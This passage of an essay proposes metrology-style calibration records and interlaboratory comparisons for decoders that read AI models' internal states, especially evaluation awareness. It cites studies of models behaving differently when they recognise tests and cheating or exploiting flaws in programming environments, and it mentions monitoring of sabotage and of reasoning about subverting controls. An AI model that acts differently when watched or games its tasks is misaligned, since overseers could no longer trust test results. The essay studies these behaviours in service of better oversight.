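| 43% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 43% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 31% |

Going from 32% to 43% hardly changes the answer, but the answer varies about sixfold depending on the effect of awareness, which is unknown. The trend still deserves attention because, as the last row shows, if awareness affected nearly every test, the tests would contain almost no evidence about how the model behaves without it. The formula also assumes that the two groups of transcripts involve similar scenarios, which is doubtful because the most extreme scenarios are often the easiest to recognize as tests.

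An outside experiment gives a first idea of the effect's size. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a programming environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is directly relevant to the 43% because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

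The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier study, so its effect is probably larger than usual. But the experiment doesn't use a decoder, so a decoder fault can't explain why the newer model reacted so much more strongly. The same model almost never cheated in most of peralice's other temptation environments but did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task, which is what one would expect if it recognized some of the tests.

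Developers could run the same kind of experiment on internal states. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Repeating such an experiment on every model in the series, with the same scenarios, would help estimate r₀ directly.

### A calibration record

To tell whether 43% is really higher than 36%, a reader needs information that metrologists would expect to find in calibration certificates and laboratory records. No developer appears to publish an equivalent for internal readings. The entries below are a proposal adapted from the requirements for traceable measurements.

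| Entry | What it would contain for this comparison |
|---|---|
| Property | The state, and whether it has to affect behavior to count |
| Models | The exact checkpoints, and whether they are the released versions |
| Instrument | Decoder version and checksum for each model, layer, and fitting data |
| Conventions | Scenarios, investigator and judge versions, their instructions, and the cut-off of 6 |
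| References | Known cases given to each decoder, with the numbers found, missed and wrongly flagged |
| Bridge | Counts from items read under both the old and new conventions |
| Uncertainty budget | Each source of error, its size, and which errors the readings share |
| Expiry | Events after which nobody should rely on the reading without a new check |
| Dependent claims | Every safety claim that uses the reading, and any retired convention behind it |

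Some of this already happens in tests of behavior. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Opus 5 could tell real conversations from synthetic copies of them. It used new prompts that brought out this ability better, which raised every model's score. It also reran its evaluations on the older models, so it could report scores under the same prompts: 95% for Opus 5, 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared the 95% with a score from an earlier system card would have been comparing results from different prompts. For the September card, Anthropic also changed the monitor model in a test of covert sabotage, and it named the new monitor and described the change.

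The bridge entry can be short if a developer reruns everything this way. It matters most when an old model or judge is no longer available, and the uncertainty budget then has to include the bridge.

The expiry entry should list events instead of a calendar date: new model weights, a different judge, a change in the audit's scenarios, or evidence of a fault in the reference cases.

The list of dependent claims is the entry that a developer is most likely to leave out, because nobody needs it until something goes wrong. Dated certificates played this part when BIPM had to correct its faulty mass calibrations. Suppose a developer learns that its judge has been counting every mention of a grader as evaluation awareness. The list might contain this entry:

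*Claim: tests of the current model are at least as informative as those of the previous one. Depends on: readings of 36% and 43%. Retired convention: judge 2, replaced in November. Bridge: 300 transcripts. Status: under review.*

The developer could then immediately identify the claims that need review. Without the list, someone would have to search every risk report and system card for arguments that implicitly rely on the old judge. Many of these would contain only a phrase such as "in line with previous models" instead of the percentage.

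### Would fresh validation be enough?

Instead of keeping all these records, a developer could test its instruments thoroughly on each new model, using cases with known answers, and ignore the readings from earlier models. This would avoid the uncertainty of a long calibration chain, and the old conventions may have been poor anyway.

The objection is right about claims of absence. If a new decoder finds all of 20 independent known cases, its sensitivity on cases of that kind is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. If it then flags none of 1,000 transcripts, the true rate of such cases is at most about 0.35%. Neither calculation uses a reading from an earlier model. Fresh validation is also the natural way to catch a retrained decoder with a blind spot, like the activation oracles that could not name the secret in their own training data. The result must still be traceable to the known cases,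 though not to any retired convention, and its reliability is limited by how closely those cases resemble natural ones.

Whether a developer still needs the old calibration data for a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If it only fixes a probe's false-alarm rate, the developer can reset it on the new model and ignore the old setting. A limit on what counts as safe has to be converted instead. For example, a developer might trust its tests as long as the decoder reads below 20%, because earlier models below that level behaved the same way in tests and in ordinary use. If the old decoder found 55% of real cases and the new one finds 85%, then, ignoring false flags, a reading of 20% on the old decoder corresponds to 20 × 85/55, or about 31%, on the new one. Validating the new decoder gives the 85%, but the developer also needs the old decoder's 55% to convert the limit.

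If the old decoder's sensitivity is unknown, the developer can set a new limit by comparing the new model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use. This works, but experience with earlier models would no longer support the limit. Choosing it after seeing the new reading would also invite suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests and wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next risk threshold. A published limit on evaluation awareness would answer the equivalent question only if readers also knew which decoder it applied to.

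To support a claim about a trend, the developer would have to validate the instruments on every model being compared, not just the newest, with the same known cases. In the example where the decoders found 72% and 86% of cases, dividing each reading by its decoder's sensitivity gives 36/0.72 = 50% and 43/0.86 = 50%, so the apparent rise disappears. This works because both readings refer to a common set of known cases, as traceability requires. If the developer had validated one decoder on secret words and the other on planted habits, the two sensitivities would not be comparable.

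The set of known cases also has to be large. With 50 cases per model, uncertainty in the two sensitivities makes the corrected difference uncertain by about 5 points, before any sampling error in the readings. With 500 cases, this falls to about 1.7 points. The older models and their decoders must also still be available for the test.

A developer could avoid these difficulties by claiming in its safety cases only that a state is absent. That may be possible for some states, such as a secret loyalty, but it no longer is for evaluation awareness, which Anthropic's own pipeline flagged as shaping behavior in 43% of audit transcripts. The developer can still argue that awareness is below a tolerable level or is not getting worse, but both arguments depend on what earlier readings meant.

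## Who could keep the references and compare laboratories?

A developer could fill in every entry of a calibration record honestly and still be wrong without anyone noticing. Metrologists guard against this by having several laboratories measure the same thing. Most countries have a national metrology institute, such as NIST in the US or the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, that keeps their measurement standards. These institutes regularly compare their results and publish the differences.

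### Recognising another country's certificates

A regulator who receives a foreign calibration certificate needs a reason to trust it. To provide one, directors of national institutes signed CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) in October 1999. Signatories recognise one another's standards and, if they choose, one another's certificates. By January 2021 the agreement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

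The agreement is not a treaty and creates no legal rights or duties, and each institute remains solely responsible for its own results. Its credibility comes from the evidence the institutes have to show one another. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) attributes its rigour to scientific comparisons combined with peer review of each institute's quality system and claimed capabilities.

The most important of these are key comparisons, which test the main techniques in a field. Each one produces a reference value, and each institute's "degree of equivalence" is the deviation of its result from that value, together with the uncertainty of the deviation. CIPM describes the reference value as usually close to the true SI value, though "not necessarily the best" approximation to it. Regional organisations also run their own comparisons and link them to the worldwide comparison through institutes that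 take part in both.

Ordinary calibration laboratories mostly rely on accreditation under the standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks a laboratory's staff, methods, uncertainty calculations and traceability for a specific list of measurements, so accreditation for calibrating weights doesn't cover thermometers. National institutes may choose accreditation or another quality system. Either way, other institutes can review their claims, sometimes with a visit.

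Accreditation now extends to certifying AI, but not to this kind of measurement. In January 2026 the British Measurement and Testing Association (BMTA) reported that UKAS had accredited the standards body BSI to certify AI. That allows BSI to issue certificates, but it doesn't show that any laboratory can correctly measure a model's internal states.

### One comparison in numbers

The latest kilogram comparison, whose results feed into the consensus value, shows how one organization can compare laboratories. To take part, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed paper on its experiment with a detailed uncertainty budget. Each institute determined the mass of one or two of its own weights and sent them to BIPM, which compared them all with a single platinum-iridium weight. Stock and colleagues explain that BIPM's own mass unit had to be "stable, but not accurate"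 for this purpose, because an error in it would shift every result equally.

The reference value was an average that gave more weight to the more precise results. These are four of the ten deviations from it:

| Institute | Deviation (µg) | Expanded uncertainty (µg) |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, Canada | +20.2 | 19.8 |
| NIST, US | −4.3 | 23.6 |
| PTB, Germany | −7.8 | 24.1 |
| METAS, Switzerland | −40.4 | 107.5 |

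The Canadian result is just outside its stated uncertainty. The Swiss result is twice as far from the reference value but well within its own uncertainty. The Canadian result is not alarming, because if ten independent laboratories all state correct 95% ranges, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result falls outside its range. The ten results also passed a joint consistency test, with a chi-squared value of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9.

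The result from Canada's NRC had a standard uncertainty of 11.8 µg, and the reference value had one of 6.4 µg. Their errors are correlated because the reference value is an average that includes NRC's result. The standard uncertainty of the difference is therefore √(11.8² − 6.4²) = 9.9 µg, and doubling it gives 19.8 µg.

The report's published table also includes a result that was left out of the calculation. One of the two weights from China's institute gave a result 195 µg away from the other. BIPM asked the institute to check its figures, the institute found no error, and they agreed to exclude that weight.

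Readers can also see which results share a source of error. The institute for Chinese Taipei used a silicon sphere whose volume and atomic spacing are traceable to measurements at PTB. The institute itself measured only the surface layer. An error in those PTB measurements could therefore affect both institutes' results. PTB also found an error in its own surface measurements, which had made the layers on its spheres seem about 14 µg too light. It concluded that its results in the two previous comparisons were similarly affected.

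### Who measures AI?

The British government has given NPL a contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The centre's tasks include research on evaluation, with a focus on highly capable systems. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, an announcement for an event on 10 November, says the work will include methods for defining what is being measured and for quantifying uncertainty, both of which would be needed for decoder readings.

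NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* offers independence, standard data sets and experience with uncertainty. But it says that competing with large technology companies would be unwise, and that continuing checks on whether AI systems conform to rules probably belong elsewhere. BIPM so far seems interested mainly in data. Its *Metrology in the Digital Age* (2025) promotes machine-readable calibration certificates, a format that could presumably hold a decoder's record as well as a balance's.

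In the US, NIST is the metrology institute and also houses CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre. NIST (2026) reports that CAISI has drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests. CAISI also belongs to a ten-member international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network completed its first joint guidance in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says this guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to generate a model's output and the criteria for scoring it.

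Members of the network have also tested models together, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. AISI says nine participants took part in the third exercise, which was on AI agents. Three of them ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). These exercises resemble key comparisons in that several institutes work on the same problem, but they were meant to improve testing practices. They also concerned what agents do, which an institute can observe without reading activations.

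### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who work inside AI companies might be able to take independent readings of models whose weights are secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

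In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so it is an obvious candidate for checking internal readings. The terms for Apollo and Transluce give an idea of the scale. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six of its people to work at OpenAI for four months. One question they will examine is whether reasoning about subverting controls would be detectable. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

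OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for doing this voluntarily.

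Giving an assessor access to evidence doesn't guarantee that other outsiders will see it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which is about how much AI is speeding up research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. That is much better than publishing nothing, but the kilogram report includes every participant's full uncertainty budget. A decoder reading published with a redacted uncertainty budget would be hard for another laboratory to check.

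### Have two laboratories read the same model?

Several groups have come close to comparing laboratories. Wang, Bau and Wallace applied the logit lens to models that another team had built and already examined with activation oracles. Two other groups each trained probes on OLMo 2 and found the largest change at the first round of fine-tuning, but one measured false alarms and the other accuracy. Chen and Anthropic's researchers reached conflicting conclusions about false statements in decoder descriptions, using different models and methods.

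A key comparison would also require both laboratories to measure the same property of the same model, state their uncertainties, and commit to their results before seeing each other's. None of these studies was designed that way. Someone may have run such a comparison without attracting much notice, since AI has no obvious counterpart to BIPM's public database of key comparisons.

The first obstacle is access to model weights. An outside laboratory can train a probe if a developer sends it labeled activations, but it needs the weights to fit a Jacobian lens or build a natural language autoencoder. The developer of a closed model therefore usually owns both the instrument and the model it measures. A metrology institute also typically owns both its Kibble balance and the masses it measures, but it then sends those masses to the BIPM for comparison.

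Unlike metal weights, reference models can become less useful when people write about them online. If a paper lists the secret words in a set of reference models, later models may learn the list in training, and any decoder built from a copy of those later models would inherit it. Suppose such a decoder names the right word 80% of the time, but would guess it correctly 30% of the time without reading the activations. If it guesses whenever reading fails, it reads the word in (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 71%, of cases. Testing it on activations from a model with no secret word would help reveal the guessing.

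It is safer to keep some reference models unpublished and retire each one after use, as laboratories use up WHO's ampoules. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for something similar with test data. AISI summarises its position as being open about methods while using "selective disclosure", partly to avoid contaminating training data.

A metrology institute seems best placed to keep such a collection. The job is mostly storing files, guarding the answers and organising comparisons, which suits an independent body and doesn't require it to compete with AI companies. Embedded assessors know the models better, but a pilot of six weeks or four months is too short to support a reference that has to last for decades. Even NPL's contract for the Centre runs only to 2030, so the collection would need a longer commitment than anyone has yet made.

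### A feasible first comparison

The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented. It uses Qwen3-8B, whose weights are open, so participants don't need a developer's permission. Researchers have already planted secret words in this model.

The coordinator makes 300 fine-tuned copies of the model. Ninety are trained to hide a secret word, and the other 210 have had similar training without one. All the copies process the same set of neutral texts, so the wording can't reveal the answer. The coordinator then publishes a checksum of the answer file, so any later change to the answers can be detected.

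Participants receive only the activations from the fine-tuned copies, which keeps the reference models secret and stops participants from simply questioning them. They build their instruments on the public model and use them to read these activations. The files are also small, since 50 tokens from each copy at all 36 layers come to less than 5 GB. There is some reason to expect this approach to work, because Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle, trained on the original model, could name secret words in fine-tuned copies. Before inviting anyone, the coordinator should test how often the oracle reports a secret where there is none.

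Before the main test, each laboratory computes activations from the public model for a few texts and checks them against the coordinator's. This catches errors in software or formatting. Each laboratory also gets activations from 200 practice copies, half with a secret, to measure its error rates. It then submits:

- the share of the 300 copies that hide a word, corrected for those error rates, with an uncertainty
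- its verdict on each copy
- its full procedure, including the layer, prompts, grader and threshold.

The coordinator opens the answers only after everyone has submitted. The true share is 30%, so the coordinator doesn't need to average the participants' results to get a reference value.

| Laboratory | Secrets found in practice | False flags in practice | Reported share | Deviation | Expanded uncertainty |
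|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 5% | 33% | +3 | 6 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 20% | −10 | 13 |
| C | 90% | 3% | 36% | +6 | 5 |

A result agrees with the reference if its deviation is no larger than its expanded uncertainty. Laboratory B therefore passes and C fails, although C's result was closer to the reference. C has the best instrument but stated too small an uncertainty, perhaps because the practice copies were easier to read than the test copies. The results from A and C differ by 3 points, and the expanded uncertainty of that difference is about 8, so comparing them without known answers would not have revealed C's error.

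This rule rewards laboratories for claiming very little, so the comparison also needs an entry requirement, like the 200 µg limit for the kilogram. A maximum standard uncertainty of 10 points would be a lenient start.

Two laboratories can report the same share of flagged copies but disagree about which ones to flag. Suppose each flags 90 of the 300 copies, but only 40 are flagged by both, when chance alone would give 27. Both would report 30% before correction, but their verdicts would have a kappa of only 0.21. The coordinator should therefore publish the overlap for every pair of laboratories, and count those that use the same decoder software or the same grader as only partly independent.

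A second round could cover evaluation awareness, for which nobody knows the right answer. When a reference value isn't appropriate, metrologists report only how each participant compares with each of the others, according to a draft revision of BIPM's guidelines. The laboratories would likewise publish how far apart their results are, without declaring any of them right.

Closed models could be included later, using the method that regional metrology organisations use. An assessor who had taken part in the open comparison could apply the same procedure inside Anthropic or OpenAI and compare the result with the company's own reading. This link to the open comparison would be weaker than the link between two kilogram comparisons, because the assessor would have to build a new decoder for the closed model. The link would show that the assessor can carry out the procedure competently, but the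 new decoder would still need testing on known cases.
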